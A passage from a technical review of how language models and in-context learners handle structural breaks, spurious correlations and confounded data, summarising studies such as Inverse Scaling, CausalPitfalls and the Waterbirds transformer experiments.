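with a standard deviation of about 196. The language model was clearly not averaging over its whole context. When the series switched back and forth several times, it adapted faster with each switch, so it seems to have learned from the context that switches were likely.

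This is good evidence that a pretrained model can respond to a break without a hint, but the break was in the level of one series, which a model can detect by comparing recent numbers with earlier ones. To detect a change in slope, it has to compare how two quantities move together, and both may keep the same mean and variance throughout.

Decision tasks come closer to testing a relation. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to imitate people in psychology experiments. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after 50 trials. Centaur shifted only weakly towards the better option, with large differences between runs, and in some runs it always chose the first option. The evidence of the swap in those runs was strong, because an option that gives a reward 80% of the time has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance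 of giving two or fewer rewards in ten trials. Centaur's training data had even included a similar task with several reversals.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. All the language models except DeepSeek made more perseverative errors (continuing with the old rule) than other errors, while people showed the opposite pattern. This result compares types of error, not how often they occurred, and some of the models were accurate overall. Both studies are from 2025, so they may say little about the strongest current models.

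Direct tests of changing relations are hard to find for forecasting models. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates seven pretrained forecasters on eight features of time series, including switching between regimes. The regime-switching test increases the gap between the levels of the regimes but does not change the relation between a covariate and the target, so a model could do well on it and still miss a break in that relation.

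### Noticing or forgetting

A model can also recover from a break without detecting it, by giving less weight to older examples. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for in-context regression with gradually drifting coefficients, gated linear attention has lower error than linear attention without gates. The gates can reduce the influence of past inputs, so they act as a learned preference for recent examples.

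This preference suits gradual drift but is less efficient for rare breaks. Suppose each example's weight falls by 10% with every new one. Even over a long stable period, the learner gets only about as much information as it would from 19 equally weighted examples. After a break, old examples still carry 48% of the total weight when the learner has seen seven new ones, and 10% when it has seen 22. A learner that detects breaks can use every example from the stable period, then discard them within a few examples of the break.

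Conventional forecasters can seem robust to a past shift because they don't use old data. *SynForecast* (2026) added one large shift in level to simulated monthly series. AutoETS, a statistical method that fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy from any shift six or more observations back. NHITS, a neural network that used only the last 18 observations, was strongly affected by shifts within those 18 but almost unaffected by earlier ones. It did not detect the earlier shifts, because its input did not include them. To distinguish a model that detects shifts from one that discards old data, an experimenter should also test it on long stable sequences.

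Old data can still be useful after a learner detects a break. *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of stock forecasting, cites earlier work showing that observations from before a break can improve forecasts by reducing variance. Suppose a learner has 12 observations from before a shift in level and four from after it, with noise of variance one. As an estimate of the new level, the average of the four new observations has an expected squared error of 0.25. The average of all 16 has an expected squared error of 0.0625 plus the square of 0.75 times the shift. Pooling is therefore better if the shift is smaller than about 0.58, even if the learner is certain that the shift happened.

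### What a break shows about causation

The relation in the advertising example was partly spurious. It broke because the company changed how it set its budget. An analyst who knows this can conclude that the old coefficient included confounding, but the break alone would not show it.

Without that knowledge, the conclusion is weaker, because causal effects also change. An antibiotic cures fewer patients once bacteria become resistant, even though its earlier cures came from killing the bacteria. A nonlinear effect can also look like a break. If sales equal ten times the square root of the advertising budget, one more unit of budget adds about 5 to sales when the budget is near 1 and about 2.5 when it is near 4. A company whose budget rises from the first range to the second will see its coefficient halve, even if the causal relation is the same.

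A spurious link can also persist through a break. In the hospital example, a technician recalibrates the machine, which raises every offset reading by two units. The slope of recovery on the offset remains 0.36 because demographics still affect both, but the intercept falls by 0.72. A Chow test on both coefficients would detect a break, but a comparison of slopes would not. As in the comparison between hospitals, the better clue that the link is spurious is that average recovery did not rise with the readings, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

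Wu and colleagues simulated a more extreme case, in which two series trend independently. In some simulations, one of the two trends doubled its pace partway through. With 50 observations, an ordinary regression still found a link between the series in 99% to 100% of runs. Their usual corrections, extended to include any break in the outcome's trend, reduced this to between 4% and 8%. But the extended corrections used the true break dates, which an analyst would normally have to estimate.

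How strongly instability suggests that a relation is spurious therefore depends on how often each kind of relation breaks. Suppose half of the candidate features are causes and half are spurious, and that over a given period 10% of causal relations and 40% of spurious ones break. The probability that a relation is spurious then rises from 50% to 80% after a break, but falls only to 40% if there is no break. None of the experiments on in-context learners tested whether a model makes this kind of inference.

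### Breaks in time and differences between groups

The Chow test works as well for comparing two hospitals as for comparing two periods, because its formula contains no dates. Invariance methods use comparisons between groups like these to look for stable relations. But a learner has to treat a difference between groups differently from a change over time.

After a break in time, the next query most likely comes from the new period, so old examples lose much of their value. But hospitals exist side by side, and the next patient may come from any of them. If a table lists all of one hospital's patients before another's, a learner that expects breaks might discard the first hospital's examples as outdated, which would be harmful if the query came from that hospital. A learner that ignores the order of its examples avoids this mistake.

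Time order also makes an unknown division much easier to find. If 30 examples in time order contain one break, it can fall in only 29 places. If they come from two unlabelled hospitals in random order, there are more than 536 million ways to divide them. A network that can average over possible break dates may therefore be unable to separate mixed groups.

Records that contain both groups and dates give more information than records with only one of them. In 2007 Zhongjun Qu and Perron extended the search for breaks to systems of equations. As *sysbreak* describes, their method allows a break to affect all the equations or only some. If the relation between a reading and recovery changes in the same month at every hospital, the cause is probably something they share, such as a new national coding rule. If it changes at only one hospital, that hospital's equipment is the first thing to check.

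## Do language models follow accidental patterns in their prompts?

A table or a set of series gives a learner little besides numbers. A prompt to a language model also contains words, and the model has learned from pretraining what those words mean and what people usually ask. This knowledge can help the model ignore an accidental pattern in the examples, but it can also lead the model to ignore what the examples show.

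Experiments from 2023 found both effects. Later models solved the best-known test of this kind, but models from 2024 and early 2025 often drew wrong conclusions from confounded data, especially when they could not run code.

### History: the experiments of 2023

Si, Friedman and colleagues studied two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). One, davinci, was only pretrained on text, while the other, text-davinci-002, was also trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning). Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. Si and colleagues then tested the models on 1,200 texts in which the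 two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

The table shows how often each model followed the feature that the dataset's creators had intended, averaged over the competing features:

| Intended feature | Competing features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | Source, length, final punctuation, certain words, capitals | 89% | 97% |
| Answer to a yes-or-no question about a passage | Question word, shared words, form of the question, passage length | 38% | 73% |
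| Whether one sentence implies another | Genre, length, negation, shared words | 32% | 66% |
| Toxicity of a comment | People mentioned, length, capitals | 46% | 46% |

A model scores 50% if it has no preference between the two features or if it gives every text the same label. The second explanation is plausible for toxicity, because davinci followed toxicity only 51% of the time even when half of the examples fitted toxicity and contradicted the competing feature.

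Some of the competing features were shared sources, like the hospitals in earlier sections. When all the positive reviews came from one website and all the negative ones from another, davinci followed the source in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for length or punctuation. When deciding whether one sentence implied another, it followed the genre of the text in 88% of cases. The instruction-tuned model followed the source of a review in 8% of cases and the genre in 34%.

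Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the competing features. On average, text-davinci-002 followed these in 30.5% of cases. Using meaningful words such as "short" and "long" as labels instead of digits raised this by 24 points, as did an instruction that named the feature. Adding a short explanation after each example raised it by 34 points, and replacing half of the examples with ones whose labels fitted only the competing feature raised it by 21. The instruction did not help davinci, which had no instruction tuning, but the other three changes each raised its rate by 14 to 19 points.

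These averages include some large failures. To steer the models towards final punctuation, Si and colleagues included eight examples in which the label matched the punctuation and contradicted the sentiment. If each rule were wrong 10% of the time, these examples would favour punctuation by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. But text-davinci-002 followed punctuation in 2% of the test cases, and in about 15% when explicitly instructed to classify by it. With the same number of contradicting examples for the source of the review, the model followed the source in 99% of cases, so it could learn from examples, but only for some features.

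Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a spurious correlate in prompts with four examples. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut", to the end of every example with one label, and then added it to test texts with the other label. On film reviews, the accuracy of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 96% to 75% with the word and to 62% with the sentence. When the trigger was only in the examples or only in the test texts, the OPT models' accuracy changed by less than five points, so the large drops came from the link between trigger and label.

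Tang and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that larger models rely more on shortcuts. The planted sentence lowered the accuracy of the four OPT models, from smallest to largest, by an average of 30, 31, 30 and 33 points across the four classification datasets. The planted word lowered it by 9, 5, 9 and 19 points, so only the largest model was much more affected than the others. When the models had to find a film director's name in a text, a planted word lowered accuracy by 16 points for the smallest OPT model and by 7 for the largest.

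The trigger had the strongest effect at the end of the text, next to the label, and the weakest at random positions. More examples generally weakened the effect. Tang and colleagues also rewrote texts in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible and found that models used the style as a shortcut. Style is the most realistic of their triggers because it can predict the label naturally, for example when one author wrote all the positive examples.

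### A lucky bet

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, including Hindsight Neglect. In a typical item from that task, David can play a game with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5, and the question is whether he made the right decision.

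The correct answer is no, because the expected value of the game is

−0.94 × 50 + 0.06 × 5 = −$46.70.

The prompt contains ten solved examples followed by a final question. In each example, the player either won money on a bet with a positive expected value or lost money on a bet with a negative one. The rule "the decision was right if the player won" therefore fits all ten examples as well as the intended rule, "the decision was right if the bet had a positive expected value." The two rules give different answers to the final question.

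Small models answered at random. Beyond about 10²² training operations, most models did worse than random because they could now pick up the accidental pattern. McKenzie and colleagues report that accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. Google's PaLM models also recovered at the largest sizes. The problem did not return with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning did little harm on tasks from the contest.

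Later models may have recovered without getting better at drawing inferences from examples. The ten examples fit both rules, but the phrase "right decision" in the question points to one of them, because people usually judge a decision by what the player knew beforehand. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models learn to infer the task from the instructions and rely less on the examples. If the question used a made-up word instead of "right decision", even an ideal learner would have no basis for choosing between the rules.

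### More examples

An accidental pattern is less likely to hold across a longer prompt. A yes-or-no feature unrelated to the label has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the labels in all four examples of a four-example prompt, so about 62 of 1,000 such features would match by chance. With 16 examples, the chance falls to 1 in 65,536, and a perfect match among 1,000 features is unlikely.

Adding more examples doesn't help when they share a source, as with patients from one hospital. If one author wrote all the positive examples and another wrote all the negative ones, every feature that distinguishes the two authors will match the label, whether there are four examples or 4,000. The user then needs examples from more authors, or examples of both labels from the same author.

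de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but that only experiments can show how well it works. The experiments covered four language models and nine families of formal tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt. Such tasks ask, for instance, whether a string of symbols obeys a hidden rule. The symbols have no everyday meaning, so a model gets less help from prior knowledge than it does with film reviews. As *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* reports, accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, and the differences between models narrowed. High accuracy on similar strings could still come from a rule that fits by accident, which is why de Wynter also tested the models on data increasingly unlike the examples.

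Examples can also correct a wrong assumption. Gema and colleagues asked reasoning models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours correlated with grades at 0.73, while several other features, such as sleep and stress, had little or no correlation. Without examples, longer reasoning made Claude Opus 4 rely less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its error rose. Some other models showed the same pattern.

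With 8 or 16 solved examples, every model's error fell, and longer reasoning stopped increasing the error for all models except o3-mini. This was a fairly easy case for learning from examples, because with 16 students an irrelevant feature typically has a chance correlation of about 0.26 with the grade, positive or negative, which is far below 0.73. The written reasoning suggests that the models often looked for the most similar students in the prompt and used their grades as a guide. That method can predict well without identifying which habits matter. The examples and the test cases came from the same group of students, so the experiment does not show how the models would do at another school.

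### Longer reasoning and irrelevant details

Gema and colleagues also gave models trivial counting questions. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add several irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar pattern on harder benchmarks. When the context contained misleading material, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy for every model and benchmark tested. The researchers generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length, and compared their accuracy. This comparison is also confounded. A model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may both write more and answer incorrectly, in which case the length did not cause the error.

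Gema and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning causes errors by sorting answers by length and, separately, by asking the model to reason for a set amount. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions fell as reasoning got longer in both tests, so longer reasoning probably did harm it. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shorter answers to 30% on its longer ones, but this pattern did not appear when they set the amount of reasoning. For that model, the extra length may have been mostly a symptom of trouble with the questions rather than its cause.

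### Confounding in supplied data

The tests so far give the model a few examples and a new case to label. Users also give language models whole datasets and ask whether one thing causes another. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark of such questions with 15 types of problem and 75 simulated datasets of more than 500 rows each.

One type is Simpson's paradox, a reversal like the one between the pooled and within-hospital slopes described earlier. In the benchmark's example, a drug seems to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old, because age confounds the comparison. The easiest version of the question names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the drug affects recovery.

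Each model answered once from the raw data in its prompt and once with the option of writing and running code. GPT-4o scored the answers against a list of criteria, such as whether the model named the confounder and reported the effect within each age group. The table gives the percentage of available points for seven of the ten models:

| Model | Confounding, no code | Confounding, code | All problems, no code | All problems, code |
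|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 | 62 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 26 | 39 | 32 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 37 | 24 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 33 | 26 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 12 | 18 | 13 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 5 | 14 | 8 |

The confounding columns cover Simpson's paradox and selection bias, in which the way cases enter a dataset creates a false link. Code helped the stronger models most on these problems, probably because they no longer had to count hundreds of rows unaided. The weakest models often wrote code that failed. On questions about which variable causes which, o4-mini's score fell from 37 to 27 with code, so Du and colleagues' summary that code brought substantial gains on every task is too strong.

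Calculation was only part of the difficulty. Even with code, GPT-4.1 scored 58 on the easiest versions of all the problems and 20 on the hardest. It could often make an adjustment when told to but did not recognise the need for one unprompted. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Only the easier questions ask for adjusted rates and confidence intervals, so a short but correct answer to a harder question could lose points for leaving them out. A score of 20 therefore does not mean 80% of the conclusions were wrong.

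A smaller experiment by Du and colleagues tested whether models rely on prior knowledge or data. They simulated a drink that either improved or harmed health, with lifestyle and health awareness as confounders, and called it "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and effect, so its answers depended on neither the name nor the data. Each model was right in two of the four cases, the accuracy expected from guessing.

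Another test used real success rates for research grants in the Netherlands. All the tested models attributed the difference between men's and women's rates to bias or Simpson's paradox, but a careful analysis found no evidence for either. The models may have mistaken random variation for a pattern, as Du and colleagues conclude. They may also have recognised the data, which come from a published study whose title states that gender contributes to funding success.

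CausalPitfalls tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark is more useful for showing which kinds of help affected performance.

### Prompts unrelated to the task

A prompt can change a model's answers even if it contains no examples and no information about the task. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for such prompts. A language model proposed 24 instructions about things like tone, persona or ritual, and a filter rejected any that used vocabulary related to the task. The researchers kept the five that gave the highest accuracy, had the language model rewrite them into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the best prompt on new questions.

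The irrelevant prompts raised Qwen3.5-27B's average accuracy over seven benchmarks to 73%. The best general-purpose prompting method reached 60%, and PromptWizard, a program that optimises relevant prompts, reached 68%. For three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts scored within about one point of the best alternative.

The gain may be partly an artefact of the comparison. On school mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B scored 83% with a standard prompt to reason step by step and 92% with an irrelevant prompt. These problems are easy for a model of this size, so the standard prompt may have lowered its score, for instance by leading it to give answers in a form that the scoring program missed. Batorski and colleagues themselves cite evidence that rigid answer matching can exaggerate the effect of prompts.

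They also found prompts that made models choose the first option, give wrong answers or return even numbers, often more reliably than a direct command did. But for the first two behaviours, they had asked the prompt writer to evoke themes of being first or of misdirection, so those prompts were related to the intended behaviour even though they were unrelated to the questions.

This sensitivity differs from following a spurious correlate in the context. The prompt contains no labelled examples that could teach the model a link between, say, a ceremonial tone and even numbers, so any such link must come from its earlier training. Removing accidental patterns from a set of examples would not remove that link.

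### Three sources of a correct answer

We can't tell from a correct answer alone how a model reached it. In Repetitive Algebra, another winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, the prompt contains nine solved equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a new equation whose answer is again 39. A model can get this right either by solving the equation or by copying the most common answer.

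For questions about spurious correlates, a correct answer can come from prior knowledge of what the features mean, from inference based on the examples, or from an explicit statistical analysis in written reasoning or code. An experimenter can separate these by changing one part of the prompt at a time:

- Changing the names while keeping the data fixed tests for prior knowledge. GPT-4o's verdict on the drink changed with its name.
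- Changing the examples while keeping the names fixed tests for inference from them. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 model passed this test for the source of a review and failed it for punctuation.
- Running the model with and without code shows how much an explicit calculation adds. Other people can also inspect the code and rerun it on altered data.

Most answers probably combine these sources. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites earlier work in which examples with wrong labels still improved performance, perhaps because they helped the model recognize a familiar task. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that in-context learning goes beyond memorizing training text, but that models do not run an independent symbolic algorithm.

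Suppose the hospital with the misleading machine has a table with columns named "state of health" and "equipment offset". A language model can guess from the names that only the first affects recovery. If the columns were named A and B, the model could not make that guess, and running a regression in code would only reproduce the confounded coefficient. If someone had swapped the two names by mistake, the model's prior knowledge would lead it to guess that the offset affects recovery.

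## Can a model be trained to ignore spurious features in its context?

When feature names don't indicate which relation is stable, a model has to learn to prefer that relation from the examples or from training. Researchers who train a transformer from scratch can choose tasks that reward it for ignoring a spurious feature. This works well for the feature used in training, but the learned procedure fails on spurious features that are much stronger or take a different form.

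### Birds and their backgrounds

*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) began with a single task, telling waterbirds from landbirds in the Waterbirds photograph dataset. Most waterbirds in the 4,795 training images appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, but in the test images the background is unrelated to the bird. Performance is usually measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because a classifier that relies on the background fails on waterbirds photographed on land.

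Harutyunyan and colleagues used a pretrained image model, DINOv2, to turn each photograph into 768 numbers. They then trained a transformer with 80 million parameters on two million sequences of these images. Each context had 512 labelled images, split evenly between the two types of bird. For each type, 10% of the images had the unusual background, so each minority subgroup had about 25 images.

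In conventional training, the transformer predicts each image's label from the labelled images before it. The resulting model did not use its context. Its worst-subgroup accuracy was 87.0% with 4 examples and 84.8% with 512. Every training sequence used the same task, so the network could store the difference between waterbirds and landbirds in its weights and classify images without the examples.

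To prevent this, Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the 768 positions differently for each sequence, using the same order for all images within it. A fixed rule about a position, such as position 12, then stops working, and the network has to learn from the labelled examples what each position means. With this change, worst-subgroup accuracy rose as examples were added to the context, from 70.9% with 4 examples to 92.6% with 512.

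### Queries that break the correlation

Shuffling makes the network use its context, but doesn't train it to ignore the background. Suppose the bird's own features make "waterbird" four times as likely as "landbird", and the background is land. If the background matches the bird in 90% of queries, a land background favours "landbird" by a factor of 9. The combined odds are 4 to 9, so the best prediction is "landbird", with a probability of 69%. If the background is unrelated to the bird, the best prediction is "waterbird", with a probability of 80%. Training therefore rewards ignoring the background only if the background is unrelated to the bird in the training queries.

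Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore inserted a separate query after each context example, drew these queries equally from all four subgroups, and trained only on the predictions for them. A mask prevents the rest of the sequence from attending to the queries, so one pass trains the model on every context length from 1 to 512. Bai's post-training of forecasters on randomized data follows the same principle. By contrast, *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning* showed that pretraining with a hidden confounder present throughout biases the predictions.

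The comparison included three conventional methods that learn only from the context. Nearest neighbour copies the label of the most similar image. Standard training fits a classifier that minimises the average error. GroupDRO minimises the error on the worst subgroup, for which it needs to know each image's background. The table gives worst-subgroup accuracy with 512 examples:

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe | CelebA |
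|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, conventional training | 84.8% | 82.0% | 26.2% |
| Transformer, shuffled positions | 92.6% | 77.5% | 26.0% |
| Transformer, shuffled positions and balanced queries | 92.0% | 90.2% | 68.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4% | 71.2% | 37.8% |
| Standard training | 88.5% | 75.7% | 49.9% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% | 61.5% |

On the original Waterbirds, balanced queries did not improve accuracy, and nearest neighbour did best. DINOv2 embeddings encode the type of bird much better than the background; a simple classifier trained on 512 images predicts the bird type with about 95% accuracy and the background with only about 65%. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore built Waterbirds-severe, where they made the background perfectly recoverable by adding a fixed vector to the embedding of every image with one background and subtracting it from the embedding of every image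 with the other. Its length equals the average length of the embeddings. On Waterbirds-severe, balanced queries raised accuracy by almost 13 points. With only 128 examples, the transformer scored 88.4% and GroupDRO 65.1%.

The task in the third dataset, CelebA, is to tell whether a person in a photograph is blond, and only a tenth of the blond people in the context are men. Balanced queries helped most on this dataset. But a larger transformer, with 120 million parameters, scored only 55.5%, and its results varied widely between training runs, possibly because Harutyunyan and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the smaller one. On a fourth dataset, where the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, the transformer scored 87.7% and standard training 87.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

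The comparison also favours the transformer, which was trained on thousands of images from the same dataset, while the conventional methods used only the context. To check for memorisation, Harutyunyan and colleagues rotated the Waterbirds inputs at test time, and accuracy did not change. However, rotating and shuffling both preserve the distances between images, so the transformer may still have learned how birds and backgrounds typically differ in this dataset.

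### A different spurious feature

The transformer trained on Waterbirds did learn something general. When Harutyunyan and colleagues swapped the two labels, its worst-subgroup accuracy fell by only about 5 points, so it was using the context to determine what the labels meant. On tasks with no planted spurious feature, it also distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy from 100 examples, and pairs of amphibian and mammal categories with 98.5% accuracy from 512.

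The same transformer had learned not to rely on backgrounds, but it relied on them completely in Waterbirds-severe, where they took another form. It classified every image in the majority subgroups correctly and every image in the minority subgroups incorrectly.

The way attention compares images may explain this. Adding the vector makes images with the same background more similar and images with different backgrounds less similar. The prediction for a waterbird on land then depends mainly on other land images, 90% of which show landbirds. Nearest neighbour has the same weakness and scored only 3.5% on Waterbirds-severe with 16 examples.

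Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest that the transformer had learned to ignore one spurious feature, the background, because its later layers contained less information about it. When tested on predicting the background from contexts in which bird and background were unrelated, the transformer was also right only 58.5% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the simple classifier trained for that purpose reached only about 65%.

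### Training on many synthetic tasks

To get a more general procedure, Harutyunyan and colleagues created many tasks from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, using 191 categories for training and 48 for testing. In each task, the transformer must distinguish two categories, such as cats and dogs. In the context, 10% of the cats have some of the 768 numbers that represent them replaced by those of random dogs, and vice versa. In the queries, half of the animals are altered this way, so the affected numbers no longer indicate the category. The two categories and the affected positions, of which there are at most 199, change from task to task.

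Two additions helped. The first gave the transformer each context example's subgroup. The second occasionally used an earlier context example as the query, so the transformer could answer by finding the match and copying its label. This encourages "induction heads", attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what followed it.

The table gives accuracy with 256 examples, for minority subgroups in the first column and for the worst subgroup in the other two:

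| Method | New iNaturalist categories | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, many tasks, all techniques | 99.0% | 92.2% | 2.3% |
| The same without shuffled positions | 95.8% | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 98.6% | 92.0% | 61.7% |
| Standard training | 98.2% | 88.1% | 65.4% |
| GroupDRO | 98.9% | 89.8% | 78.6% |

The first column is weak evidence of robustness, since even standard training is almost perfect there. The Waterbirds result is better evidence, because the transformer had never trained on that dataset and still matched the version that had. But the balanced queries added little to this success. A transformer trained on many tasks with shuffled positions and conventional queries already scored 89.7%, and balanced queries alone raised this to 90.0%.

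On Waterbirds-severe the procedure failed almost completely. Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the length of the added vector and found that the transformer handled it until it reached about 40% of the average image's length. This vector shifts all of an image's numbers in a consistent direction, whereas the synthetic tasks had changed some of them to values from another real image. Shuffling the positions made the failure worse, and it is unclear why.

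### Two hidden groups

In these tasks, each context has a single source. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) builds two groups into every training episode. Its model receives examples with yes-or-no features and returns a logical rule, such as "fever and cough, or chills and body aches". The model trains only on synthetic episodes of 24 to 48 examples. The true rule can draw on 6 to 12 features, and three other features are spurious.

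In the first half of an episode, a spurious feature is present in 30% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones. In the second half, the percentages are reversed. Phua then shuffles the examples and does not tell the model which half each came from. Phua intends this to teach the model to reject features that work in one half and fail in the other.

However, shuffling removes the evidence for this. Over the whole episode, a spurious feature is present in

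½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.5

of the positive cases, and in the same share of the negative ones. It looks like a coin toss. The three spurious features do correlate slightly with one another, at 0.16, because they all reverse together, but this pattern is the same for both labels. In practice, the episodes train the model to discard irrelevant columns, some of which match the label by chance in a small sample. They don't train it to compare groups.

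Phua tested robustness by adding up to 32 distractors, features that can predict the label but aren't part of the true rule. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every setting, and was 97.6% with 32 distractors that each matched the label 90% of the time. But those distractors also predict the label in the scored cases, so a model could score well by using them. For example, the rule "distractors 1 and 2, or distractors 3 and 4" detects 1 − 0.19² = 96.4% of positive cases and wrongly accepts 1 − 0.99² = 2.0% of negative ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative cases, its accuracy is 97.2%, almost the same as the model's. Settings with distractors unrelated to the label are more informative, and in those the model ignored irrelevant columns fairly well.

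The training objective also includes a penalty intended to favour causal features. It requires that flipping the features in a clause make the clause false. But flipping any feature in an "and" clause does this, whether or not the feature is causal. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy on real datasets only from 74.8% to 74.1%, well within the variation between runs. Phua's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, never remove the two-group training, so there is no evidence that it helped.

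### Unlabelled examples from the new setting

Gupta and colleagues, whose transformers adapt to a setting from unlabelled examples, also proved a theorem about groups absent from training. The theorem assumes normally distributed features within each label and an infinitely long context.

Unlabelled examples can reveal two clusters but not which label each one has, so the learner has to infer this from the training groups. Suppose that in training, positive cases centre on 2 and negative cases on −2. If a new group has clusters at 3 and −1, the learner assigns the positive label to the cluster at 3. The theorem guarantees the best possible predictions when the new group is more similar to some training group than to any training group with its labels exchanged. If positive cases in the new group centre on −1 and negative cases on 1, this condition fails, and the learner assigns each cluster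 the wrong label. The theorem also proves only that a suitable algorithm exists, not that training finds it.

The new settings in the experiments differed in features such as handwriting, rotation and image damage. On images with artificial damage, the method scored 38.3% without context and 39.2% with 100 context images, compared with 31.8% for pooled training. Most of the gain therefore came from training with context rather than from adapting at test time. The architecture alone doesn't explain the gain, because in the worst test setting the same kind of transformer trained without context scored 8.3%, compared with 9.5% for pooled training and 18.8% for the full method.

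Gupta and colleagues leave changes in spurious correlations to future work, but the method could in principle handle them. A series of unlabelled photographs with many apparent waterbirds on land would indicate that the background was no longer useful. The transformer would need training groups in which the background is useful to different degrees to learn this.

### When ordinary training favours causes

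Special training tasks may not always be necessary. In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) found conditions under which ordinary training produces a predictor that relies almost entirely on causes. They call the effect "correlation crowding-out". When several causal features correlate strongly, the weights for their shared direction grow quickly while other weights stay small. Attention then favours the causes and suppresses features that are effects of the outcome.

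A linear regression gives some intuition for the head start. Suppose 20 causes, each with a variance of one, have pairwise correlations of 0.8, and a spurious feature with the same variance is unrelated to them. The variance along the causes' shared direction is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2, so gradient descent learns that direction 16.2 times as fast as the spurious feature. By the time it has learned 99% of the causes' shared weight, it has learned about 25% of the spurious feature's. Linear regression eventually learns the rest of the spurious feature's weight too, whereas Zhang and colleagues prove that their transformer converges to the causal predictor.

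The proof covers a simplified transformer, data from a minimal causal chain, and cases where one causal direction is dominant enough. The paper also reports the effect in experiments on images and text. But the result concerns features that a network learns to use during training, so it does not show that a trained in-context learner will rely more on causes than on other features in a new table, where the causes may be weakly correlated or few.

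*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite outcome in other cases. It treats training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, plus N times the extra bits per example caused by the predictor's errors, where N is the number of examples.

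Suppose a predictor based on the background needs 100 bits plus 0.3 per example, one based on the bird needs 1,000 plus 0.1 per example, and one that also identifies where each photograph came from needs 5,000 and makes no avoidable errors. The background predictor needs the fewest bits up to 4,500 examples, the bird predictor from there to 40,000, and the third predictor beyond that, although it may fail in a new place. More data can therefore first improve robustness and then reduce it. More diverse groups make the background less predictive, so the network stops using it sooner. In experiments with coloured and watermarked digits, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks switched features in the order this account predicts.

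### Outside the training range

An in-context learner can also fail when its context contains no spurious feature at all. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on noiseless polynomials whose inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. They then widened the range of the coefficients. Least squares remains exact in this test because the examples fully determine the function. The table gives the transformer's squared error on straight lines, and that error as a share of the error from always predicting zero:

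| Range of coefficients | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Share of the error from predicting zero | 0.002% | 2% | 16% | 39% | 61% |

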